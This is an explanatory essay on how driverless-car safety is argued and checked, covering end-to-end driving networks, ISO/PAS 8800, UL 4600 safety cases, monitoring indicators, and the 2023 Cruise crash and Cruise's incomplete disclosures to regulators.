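Wayve, which Alex Kendall started in 2017, sells an end-to-end system to carmakers such as Nissan. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall defends the approach on commercial grounds, saying that Wayve can adapt one large network to each customer's needs instead of building a new one every time. The carmaker has to show that the vehicle is safe, but Wayve knows how it trained the network, so the evidence is split between the two companies.

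Waymo's design falls between the modular and end-to-end approaches. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a foundation model whose parts exchange "embeddings", long lists of numbers that can carry much more information than a bounding box. Waymo trains the whole model end to end, but the model also outputs objects and road layouts in a form that other software can check. One part, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. For instance, if a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, this part can prompt the car to turn around.

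A separate onboard layer then checks every path the model proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says this layer tests each path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo calls the layer "non-negotiable" and warns that a pure end-to-end system is a black box. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, made the same point in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the best models "still hallucinate" and that a car can't press refresh. Waymo competes with companies that use pure end-to-end systems, so it has a commercial reason to say this. But Waymo has also given up most of the old modular approach, and now prefers a few large models to many small ones, which it dismisses as "modular spaghetti".

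Waymo's layer is a doer/checker design, but its checker also uses AI. Such a checker may judge complicated traffic better than a short list of rules would. But engineers can't verify it as thoroughly as they could a simple program, so it needs its own safety argument.

Nvidia supplies carmakers with both a doer and a more traditional backup. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, these are an end-to-end system and a "parallel classical safety stack". Nvidia told S&P Global that its software also contains tens of thousands of monitors, which detect errors so that the car can ignore unreliable results.

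In August 2026 Nvidia released Alpamayo 2 Super for commercial use. This driving model outputs a planned path and a written explanation for it. Nvidia says the explanation helps developers work out whether a mistake began in perception, reasoning or action, which would restore one of the benefits of separate modules. But the explanation is also an output of the network, and it may sound sensible without describing what caused the decision. The model also runs in the cloud, where developers use it as a "teacher" for smaller networks that go into cars, so its explanation doesn't establish why a car using one of those networks braked.

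The appendix's limit to supervised learning is also outdated. Waymo trains its driving system partly by reinforcement learning in simulation, and Nvidia used it for Alpamayo 2 Super. The appendix does cover two methods that have since become central. It warns that compression with a teacher network can affect robustness. It also warns that transfer learning, which reuses what a network learned for another task, can harm safety, so a team should disclose it and test the result again. Under that rule, Waymo would have to document what its driving model takes from Gemini, a general-purpose model trained on a vast range of data.

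### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

UL 4600 had already dealt with machine learning in 2020. In December 2024 ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, usually known as ISO/PAS 8800. It adapts ISO 26262 for faults in AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to cases where an AI system works as built but performs badly. Its chapters on data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring cover much the same topics as Appendix B in far more detail.

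One addition is a model for tracing a dangerous error back to its cause. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a dataset that lacks a certain kind of animal. The trigger is such an animal on the road, which the network fails to detect. The root cause is the dataset's incomplete specification, so the remedy is to correct the specification, not just add a few pictures.

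ISO/PAS 8800 also differs from the white paper in the order of work. Wood and colleagues collect documents along the way and use them to build a safety case. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that under ISO/PAS 8800, a team builds the safety argument and defines the requirements before it manages data and develops the model. This should help the team collect the evidence it needs.

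ISO does not specify how good the evidence has to be. It considers detailed requirements impossible because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly, so each project has to make its own argument. Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that its product supports ISO/PAS 8800 unless they also read the argument. Outside assessments call for the same caution. TÜV Rheinland has assessed Nvidia's Level 4 system against ISO/PAS 8800 and two other standards, but it assessed the safety planning and testing strategy rather than whether the finished system drives safely.

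The method suits a component with a narrow task. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to an AI system that estimates a battery's remaining charge. The system has no complex sensors and outputs one quantity, which engineers can compare with a reference value.

An end-to-end driving network is much harder to fit into this scheme. ISO/PAS 8800 is open to any AI method, but its detailed guidance on deriving requirements is for supervised learning, as is the example argument in ISO's draft of August 2024. ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves hazard analysis to other standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, which has not been done for Level 3 systems. With an end-to-end network, this step almost disappears. The component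 does nearly all the driving, so its main requirement is to drive safely, which the team already had to demonstrate.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) tries to build a safety argument for a car that uses a language model, starting from the danger of delayed steering. It finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete, and notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment. It also distinguishes the work of the model's provider from that of the engineers who put the model in a car. Carmakers face the same division with any driving network they buy. ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 for revision since February 2026.

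### Can anyone argue that an end-to-end system is safe?

One option is to set requirements for the car's behaviour instead of its components. Topan, Anand and colleagues give illustrative targets in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*.

| Requirement | Type of system | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No needless emergency braking at high speed | Level 2 | At most one failure in 10,000 hours |
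| No collisions that may cause serious injury when crossing traffic at a junction | Advanced Level 2 | At most one dangerous conflict in 20,000 hours |
| No camera errors about obstacles that matter for a lane change | Level 4 | At most one failure in 10,000 hours |

A team can test the first two on an end-to-end network because they concern only what the car does. The third requires the network to report what it detects, which is a practical reason to keep some readable outputs.

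Under the rule used for test mileage, a team needs about 60,000 failure-free hours to support the 20,000-hour target. That is feasible, particularly since Topan and colleagues would select the relevant junctions from recorded drives and replay them in simulation. But their target for fatal failures is one per 10 million to 100 million hours. Testing even the lower figure directly would take 30 million hours, far more than a test fleet can drive before release.

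A checker could close much of this gap. Suppose the driving network makes a potentially fatal mistake once every 10,000 hours, and the checker misses one in 1,000 of those mistakes. If the two fail independently, the car has a fatal failure once every 10 million hours. The team could support the first figure with about 30,000 hours of driving and the second with about 3,000 staged mistakes, if the checker caught them all.

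As with redundant sensors, shared causes of failure would undermine this result. If just 1% of the network's mistakes also cause the checker to fail, the car fails eleven times as often. A checker with its own sensors and conventional software is less likely to make the same mistakes as the network. Waymo calls its checker independent, but it also says that its foundation model generates both the car's path and signals for validating that path. The same model underlies the simulator that tests the driver and the "critic" that grades it. Sharing a model may be an efficient way to build good software, but it could also lead to shared errors, and Waymo doesn't say in either of its two accounts of the design how often the driver and the checker fail together.

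## UL 4600, 2020: a standard for the argument that a vehicle is safe

Wood and colleagues recommended simulations, track tests and road driving, but did not explain how to combine the results into one judgement of a car's safety. UL 4600 requires the developer to set out that judgement as a safety case. Most of the standard covers what the case must include and how other people should check it.

### From a talk to a standard

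The project began about a month after the Uber crash in Tempe. On 26 April 2018, Michael Wagner gave a talk about automated driving at an Underwriters Laboratories event. Wagner ran Edge Case Research, which advises developers of autonomous systems on safety. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Deborah Prince, who managed UL's standards programme, then began discussing a standard with him. Philip Koopman, Edge Case Research's chief technology officer and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, led the technical work. He later told Congress that he was the standard's primary author (Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*). Koopman and Wagner had also written the 2018 paper behind the white paper's doer/checker design.

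UL Standards & Engagement's *Wired Features Work to Create UL 4600, the Standard for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) reports that UL had a draft by March 2019, when it was still forming an advisory panel. UL released a review draft that October and a voting draft in December. The public copy of the voting draft, Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019), is almost identical to the first edition.

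A panel of 31 experts approved the text after UL received hundreds of comments. The panel included people from Uber, Argo AI, Aurora, Intel, Nissan, the insurer Liberty Mutual, the US Department of Transportation and the consumer group Center for Auto Safety. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), who presented the standard for Edge Case Research, also list Baidu and Infineon among its industry supporters. So three of the white paper's eleven companies also backed UL 4600.

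| Edition | Main changes |
| --- | --- |
| April 2020 | First edition, with detailed lists for cars and light cargo vehicles |
| March 2022 | Revised rules on safety cases, hazards, sensors and object tracking; a larger role for the independent assessor; a right for occupants to get out safely on demand |
| March 2023 | Examples for heavy trucks |

UL had started work on a separate truck standard, but according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*, the panel found too few differences between trucks and cars to justify one. UL originally expected to update UL 4600 about once a year but has not kept to that pace. In June 2026, the catalogue entry for UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) still listed the third edition as the most recent. Engineers have continued to use the standard. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO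 5083* (2026), for example, combines it with a newer ISO document.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces safety cases to British rules for chemical plants in the 1980s. The definition of a safety case in UL 4600 comes from a British defence standard.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the product, for example that a car can stop within 25 metres from 50 km/h. The evidence might be a report on brake tests. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim, including why tests on a smooth track are relevant to a worn city street. Without it, an assessor would have to guess what each test report was for. Engineers divide large claims into smaller ones until they can support each one directly, and often draw the result as a tree.

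These arguments are usually inductive, meaning the evidence makes the conclusion likely without proving it. Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises would give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. An argument that relies on a brake service every 20,000 km may be valid, but it becomes unsound if a fleet operator skips services.

Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), known as UL 4600, lets a developer use cameras alone or add lidar and radar, and organise its engineering in any reasonable way. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman told Mobility Engineering. The white paper recommended at least two types of sensor, whereas UL 4600 requires the developer to argue that the sensors it chose are good enough. The standard does require a few specific documents, such as a hazard log, in which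 engineers record the hazards they have found, but it doesn't specify how they should find them.

The case covers the "item", UL's word for the vehicle together with everything else its safety depends on, which may include maps, data networks and maintenance staff. A loss can be injury to a person, damage to property or the environment, or the death of an animal. Koopman and Widen point out that UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole item, which ISO 26262 does not require.

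A developer can still use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the parts of the safety case they suit. UL 4600 doesn't cover whether a human driver can take over safely, so it gives little guidance on handovers, a major subject of the white paper.

### "Did you think of that?"

Each clause states a requirement and then lists prompt elements, which are things the safety case must or should consider. Koopman describes them as a list of "Did you think of that?" questions. The prompts include lightning that strikes a moving vehicle and a black tyre tread lying on fresh black asphalt. UL (2021) explained to the US standards agency NIST that the prompts have four grades, which determine how easily a developer can leave one out.

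| Grade | When the developer may leave the item out |
| --- | --- |
| Mandatory | Never |
| Required | Only if it cannot apply to this product, and the case explains why |
| Highly recommended | For a recorded reason |
| Recommended | Freely |

A prompt about vehicles that drive in a convoy, for instance, cannot apply to a robotaxi that always drives alone.

A developer might try to avoid difficult prompts by defining a narrow operational design domain. UL 4600 allows this only if the developer argues that the exclusion itself does not create an unacceptable risk. UL (2023) gives the example of a car that isn't designed for snow but runs into unforecast snow in the middle of a trip. The developer could argue, with evidence for both points, that the car can stop safely in its lane and that snow is rare enough in that city for the occasional stop to be an acceptable risk. This argument might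 work in Phoenix but would be hard to defend in Denver.

Another of UL's examples is a fire scene. A crowd is in the street among hoses and burning debris, the traffic lights are out, and injured people are calling robotaxis to take them to hospital. The developer has to show that it considered such a scene and that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the car doesn't have to serve the injured people.

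#### Machine learning and data

Chapter 8 covers sensing, perception and machine learning. Under clause 8.4.1 of the voting draft, a developer who claims that a car's perception is good enough must report at least its false negative and false positive rates, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). The false negative rate is how often the system misses a real object, and the false positive rate is how often it detects an object that isn't there. Both matter because a team can improve either one at the expense of the other. For example, a detector that reports a pedestrian in every frame never misses one, but its false detections would keep the car almost at a standstill.

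UL 4600 also covers the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, including machine-learning training data, test data and reports from the field, and of imprecise or incomplete simulation models. A developer that cites a detection rate of 99.9% therefore also has to argue that the test pictures resemble the streets where the car will drive, and will continue to as new kinds of vehicle appear. Appendix B of the white paper gives more practical advice on how to build a dataset, but UL 4600 is more useful to the person who has to decide whether the dataset is good enough.

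### One branch of a safety case

As a teaching example, Koopman (2021) divides the claim that a system avoids pedestrians into claims that the car detects pedestrians, steers around those it has detected, and stops if it can't. The version below is also an illustration, with invented figures, and splits the task into perception, prediction, braking and maintenance.

Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis at up to 50 km/h on city streets. It cannot support the claim that the car will never hit a pedestrian, so it claims that the car will hit the pedestrian in at most 30 of every million encounters where someone steps into its path far enough ahead for it to stop. The company then divides those 30 collisions among the four sub-claims.

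| Sub-claim | Evidence | Failures allowed per million encounters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception: the car detects a pedestrian at least 40 metres away | Labelled road recordings, staged tests at night and in rain | 10 |
| Prediction: it recognizes in time that the person may enter its path | Replays of recorded crossings | 10 |
| Braking: it stops within 25 metres from 50 km/h on a wet road | Track tests | 5 |
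| Maintenance: sensors stay clean and aligned, and brakes keep their performance | Service records, self-tests, spot checks | 5 |

The company can add the four allowances because any one of these failures is enough to cause a collision. Wagner and Carlan recommend a more detailed version of this calculation, a quantitative fault tree, in which engineers estimate how often each cause occurs and how the causes combine.

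The sub-claims also depend on one another. At 50 km/h the car travels 13.9 metres per second. If it takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 23 metres to stop. If it detects a pedestrian at 40 metres, the remaining 17 metres give the prediction software 1.2 seconds to work out what she will do. If heavy rain cuts the detection range to 30 metres, the software has only half a second, and tests that gave it 1.2 seconds are the wrong evidence for those conditions.

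#### A prompt exposes a gap

The company tests its detector on 300,000 pedestrians, and the detector misses none. By the rule used for test mileage, this result supports a miss rate below 10 per million with 95% confidence, so the perception claim looks sound.

A prompt might concern people who use wheelchairs or other mobility aids. Suppose the team searches its test set and finds only 300 wheelchair users. Detecting all 300 would support a miss rate below 1%, which is a thousand times weaker than the claim. A detector that missed 0.5% of wheelchair users would still have a better than one-in-five chance of detecting all 300.

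The company also plans to serve a hospital, and expects wheelchair users in 1% of encounters. If the vehicle missed 0.5% of them, they would account for 50 misses per million encounters, more than the company allowed for all causes. A wheelchair user would go undetected 500 times as often as the company's target allowed for the average pedestrian.

After adding pictures of wheelchairs to the training data, the team would still need another 300,000 clean tests to support a miss rate of 10 per million for wheelchair users alone. A better plan is to add a second check that uses lidar to look for any solid object in the car's path. If 3,000 staged tests of each system produce no misses, the team can argue that each misses fewer than one wheelchair user in 1,000. Two independent systems at that rate would both miss the same person one time in a million. If 1% of the detector's misses have a cause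 that also makes the lidar check fail, the figure rises to about 11 in a million, close to the original target.

Until the tests are finished, the company could limit the cars to 30 km/h near the hospital, where they would need about 10 metres to stop instead of 23. It could not sensibly exclude wheelchair users from the operational design domain, because they will cross the road whether or not the company has planned for them. The prompt should also lead the team to recheck its prediction claim, because software that learned from people on foot may misjudge an electric wheelchair that sets off quickly from the kerb.

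The car can still fail in ways that no branch of this tree covers. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It braked hard and stopped, then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. All four sub-claims in the table concern the seconds before an impact. The safety case needs another sub-claim, that the car stays where it is after a collision until someone has located the injured person. UL describes its lists as non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add to them. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show after release when a claim is false.

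### Who checks the case

UL 4600 requires a self-assessment, in which the development team examines its own safety case, and an independent assessment, in which someone outside the team examines it again.

*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes the independent assessor's role in the 2020 edition as mainly an audit of whether the case was complete and its parts traceable, with the technical judgement left to the developers. The assessor would have confirmed that the robotaxi company had a test report for its perception claim. According to *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)*, the 2022 edition requires the assessor to examine the technical substance as well. This was probably the most important change in any edition, because the assessor should now also ask whether 300 wheelchair users are enough.

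The assessor can be an employee of the same company if they work independently of the developers. Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm, but the standard doesn't require it. The car doesn't receive a certificate after a successful assessment, and the company doesn't have to announce the result.

### A standard without a pass mark

When Underwriters Laboratories (2020) announced UL 4600, it said the standard has no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable risk levels. A developer has to report how often its car misses objects, but the standard sets no maximum rate.

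Koopman replies that the industry had not settled on a technology, so fixed tests would have favoured some designs and soon gone out of date. This is convincing for tests of components, since a required detection rate, for example, would make no sense for an end-to-end network.

The reply is weaker for the vehicle as a whole, since a limit on deaths per kilometre would apply equally to every design. But as Kalra and Paddock showed, no developer can measure a death rate before release, so a developer would still have to argue that its vehicle can be expected to meet the limit. A regulator also could not simply demand a safety case that is 95% certain, because *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any proposed method of calculating such a figure gives trustworthy results. UL 4600 can therefore do without a pass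 mark, as long as a government or some other body decides how much risk is acceptable.

### Who decides what "safe" means

UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk as defined by the safety case, and "acceptable" as sufficient to achieve the overall risk determined in the safety case. These definitions are circular, so if nobody else decides how much risk is acceptable, the developer does. One company could aim to match the average driver's risk and another to halve it, and both could conform.

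Koopman and Widen make this criticism themselves, noting that the definition gives latitude to whoever writes the case. In another paper, they argue that a car should have to meet several criteria at once. It should be safer than human drivers overall, and it should not drive negligently or transfer risk to vulnerable people. Under such a rule, the robotaxi company could not offset a high risk to wheelchair users with a low risk to everyone else. Koopman (2024) proposes redefining "acceptable" along these lines to require that a car meet every constraint in a set of safety constraints.

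This would be a good answer, but it isn't in the 2023 edition, which leaves the question of what risk society should accept to law and policy. UL 4600's defenders have done less to answer this criticism within the standard than any other. An independent assessor can object to a weak target, but can't cite a number in the standard to support the objection.

### Leveson's objection and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that safety cases are a good idea. She set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), nine years before UL 4600. Her main objection is confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. In *NYTimes*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, she added that reviewers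 have the same bias. She also thought it impractical to expect regulators to have the expertise to judge every argument individually, and preferred prescriptive rules based on past experience.

The best-known example is the crash of an RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, the judge who led the inquiry recalled in a speech (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with another defence company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the inquiry in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

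Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. Those who worked on it widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This was a clear example of confirmation bias, and the independent adviser did not correct it.

Haddon-Cave blamed the way people had prepared the Nimrod's safety case, but he still thought safety cases were worth preparing. In a passage that Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes, he wrote that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Critics sometimes read the inquiry as a broader criticism of safety cases. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, for example, says that the report named the use of safety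 cases as a major contributor to the accident.

Leveson had written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, disputes this, arguing that drilling at sea is dangerous under any rules, so comparing industries reveals little about the value of safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, also replying to Leveson, reject the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case without this bias.

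#### Do the prompts help?

UL 4600's main protection is its long list of prompts, written by people who don't work for the developer. A team that would never think to check its test data for wheelchair users has to address the question if it is on the list. The prompts also address a separate criticism, that engineers get too little guidance on how to write a good safety argument. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) includes this in its list of published criticisms.

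Prompts help people notice a topic, but they don't stop a team from accepting weak evidence about it. The robotaxi company could truthfully write that its 300 tests with wheelchair users produced no misses, and move on. The assessor then has to object, but may fail to, as the Nimrod's adviser did. One remedy is to give somebody the job of attacking the case. Wagner and Carlan invite readers to attack their own template by searching for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence seems to support it.

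Leveson's alternative also has problems. Leveson (2014) argued that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because engineers don't select what to tell the regulator. That is true of a brake test with a fixed speed and distance, but less true of a rule requiring tests with a representative set of pedestrians, because engineers have to decide who is representative. In 2020 there was also little experience with driverless cars on which to base detailed rules.

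So her objection holds as a warning about how companies write and review safety cases, but it doesn't show that a developer of driverless cars would have done better without one. The warning may become more important as the cars' record improves. A team whose cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles safely has a much better reason than the Nimrod's engineers had to believe that its vehicle is safe anyway, so it may look less hard for cases where it isn't.

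### Why the public may never see it

A developer does not have to show its safety case to the public or to any outside company. The assessment report states how far the case conforms to UL 4600, but not what the case contains. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

Companies can reasonably withhold software designs and detailed test data as trade secrets, the usual defence for keeping a safety case private. That defence doesn't explain why a company should be able to hide its risk target, its list of excluded conditions or a failed assessment. Secrecy also makes confirmation bias harder to correct, because it excludes the readers who have the least to gain from believing the case. Wagner and Carlan, who work with developers, write that regulators often receive "incomplete and optimistic views of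 risk".

Some companies have published part of their reasoning. Uber's self-driving division released a safety case framework on 16 July 2019, two weeks after the white paper, and Aurora has published the top four levels of its argument. A framework lists the claims a company intends to support without including the evidence, so an outsider can see that Aurora claims its vehicle is fail-safe but can't check whether it is.

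### Who profits from a long standard

Koopman led the drafting while he was an executive of Edge Case Research, which sells help with safety cases, including a catalogue of safety performance indicators and software for keeping a case up to date. The company had also reviewed Uber's framework. A demanding standard of nearly 300 pages creates work for such companies. UL has an interest as well. The nonprofit that issues the standard doesn't sell assessments, but a related for-profit company does, and that company had a seat on the panel. By 2021, UL was offering training courses in UL 4600.

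The defence is stronger here than on secrecy. Koopman's position was public, and the panel that voted on his text included companies that would have to pay for any unnecessary requirement. Developers can use their own staff as assessors instead of UL, Edge Case Research or any other outside firm, which someone trying to create a market for assessments would hardly have allowed. But the panel also had a conflict of interest, because Uber, Argo AI and Aurora were voting on rules for their own products, and developers benefit from being able to use an in-house assessor and keep the result private.

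## Checking the safety argument after deployment

A careful assessor may still approve a safety case that contains a false claim, because much of the evidence dates from before the cars entered regular service. Traffic changes, developers update the software, and engineers overlook things. UL 4600 therefore treats a safety case as an argument that events on the road can disprove. When a safety performance indicator crosses its limit, the developer has to find out what is wrong with the argument.

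### What counts as an indicator

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a metric with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. The metric must be measured, not derived from theory. The threshold depends on the rest of the car. A camera that misses 1% of objects may be good enough if other sensors catch nearly all the objects it misses, but dangerous if it is the only sensor.

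A general performance figure has no such threshold or claim. Koopman and Kane's example is how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. Even Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is a general performance figure unless a claim in its safety case depends on it.

A breach means that something the engineers believed is false. The claim may have been too ambitious, based on weak evidence, or dependent on an assumption that doesn't hold on the road. But a single bad event is not always a breach. If a company allows one incident of some kind per 100 million km, there is about a 10% chance of one in the first 10 million km even if the claim is true, so engineers have to look at the history of the whole fleet.

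According to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, developers following UL 4600 can't rely only on lagging indicators, such as crashes, and also need leading ones, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. They must record which version of the product each measurement belongs to and consider whether a software update calls for new indicators.

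Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for Volkswagen companies, also explain that although a breached indicator counts against its claim, the claim can still be false when the indicator hasn't been breached. A large safety case also has too many claims for engineers to measure them all. They suggest watching for cases where somebody gets hurt and none of the lower-level indicators was breached beforehand, since this would mean the company is measuring the wrong things.

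### Eighteen missed pedestrians

Suppose a safety case claims that a company's cars miss at most one pedestrian per million kilometres. The fleet drives 10 million km and records 18 misses, where the claim allows an average of 10. If misses happen independently and at exactly the claimed rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10. The chance of 18 or more is

P(*X* ≥ 18) = 1 − Σ e^(−10) 10^*k* / *k*! ≈ 0.014,

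where the sum runs from *k* = 0 to 17.

Bad luck is therefore possible, with a probability of about 1.4%, but it is a poor explanation. For a count of 18, the usual 95% range for the true rate is 1.1 to 2.8 misses per million km.

The company should choose its alarm level before it sees the data. If it sets the level at 18 misses, a fleet that misses pedestrians at twice the claimed rate still has a 30% chance of staying below it. With a lower level, the company would catch more real problems but also get more false alarms. Even if each indicator has a 1.4% chance of a false alarm, a company that tracks 100 indicators would have one or two false alarms at a typical review.

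Once the count of misses reaches 18, engineers should first check the count itself. A better tool for reviewing recordings may have found misses that the old one overlooked. In that case, the cars are no worse than before, but the original evidence undercounted misses. Next, engineers would sort the misses by software version, city, weather and type of pedestrian. If 12 of the 18 followed one update, the update is the most likely cause. If most came from cars with dirty lenses, the claim about maintenance may be false.

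The engineers also need to work out how the misses affect the safety of the whole car. If lidar detected all 18 pedestrians whom the camera missed, the claim that the car avoids pedestrians may still hold. If not, the company may have to slow the cars down, keep them off some streets or ground the fleet while it repairs the software. It could also raise the limit to two misses per million km, but only with a new argument that the rest of the car can compensate for that many misses.

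None of this helps if the company has chosen a poor indicator. Suppose the fleet records only five misses, well under the allowed average, but all five involve wheelchair users, who make up 1% of the pedestrians it meets. The overall indicator would still look good, even though the chance of five or more misses among wheelchair users would be less than one in ten million if misses were spread evenly across pedestrians.

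How the company learns about a miss also matters. If it counts a miss only when lidar detects someone the camera did not, it leaves out the people neither sensor detected. Those misses are the most dangerous, and driving more kilometres will not add them to the count.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in Koopman and Widen's example belonged to Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM). The crash shows the harm that can result when an indicator is missing. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with officials, while the engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash. Cruise (2024) filed the results with a California regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into one timeline and draws safety lessons that both firms had treated as outside their scope.

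At 9:29 p.m., a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She took 2.6 seconds to walk through the Cruise car's lane, and during that time the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. Oncoming traffic then stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The Cruise software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that one might hit the other.

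The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. It braked about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath.

The car stayed still for about a twentieth of a second, then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped early because a wheel was slipping against her body, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her legs throughout.

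The car was carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software was supposed to choose between pulling over and staying put based on the type of collision. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact, after which pulling out of traffic would often be sensible. The assumption that the car would locate a person before moving again proved false. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for a remote operator, and suspects that earlier complaints about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic influenced the design.

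Exponent found no hardware or software failure, although an error in the car's map contributed to the decision to move. Like the Tempe crash, this one therefore mainly concerns the safety of the intended functionality. Any safety argument for the design would have needed at least the claims below, and engineers could have measured how well they held before anyone got hurt.

| Claim | What happened | A possible indicator |
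| --- | --- | --- |
| The software keeps track of people near the car | It began losing track of the woman two seconds before impact | Nearby people whom the software loses while a camera still shows them |
| The car can tell what kind of collision it has had | It classified the collision as a side impact | Errors in classifying staged and minor collisions |
| Pulling over after such a collision reduces risk | The car dragged her about 20 feet | Movements after a collision before a person has checked around the car |

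Counting crashes would have been much less useful. Cruise estimated that a collision involving this fault and a risk of serious injury would recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so the most likely number of such crashes up to then was zero. The chief executive called the event an "edge case" and kept the fleet running. But at that rate, a fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did by October 2025, would have a crash like this every five to 50 weeks.

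### What Cruise told the authorities

Contractors at Cruise's remote-assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still dragging the woman. One later recalled seeing the car pull over. Cruise still classified the event as a minor collision for about two hours. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer who had looked at the centre's data posted a message telling the company's wider staff about the dragging.

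Ratiu and colleagues consider dependable data collection one of the less doubtful parts of their argument for indicators. Cruise collected data well enough, but the contractors who had seen the evidence were in a different place from the managers who needed it, and the managers were busy correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first impact.

By the time Cruise briefed officials on 3 October, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging. Cruise planned to show a 45-second video without explaining it. In several meetings, poor internet connections disrupted the video and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments saw the whole video and discussed it.

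The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, received a copy of the video that day. But Cruise's written report left out the dragging, as did another report ten days after the crash. Journalists saw a version of the video that ended before the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

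Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

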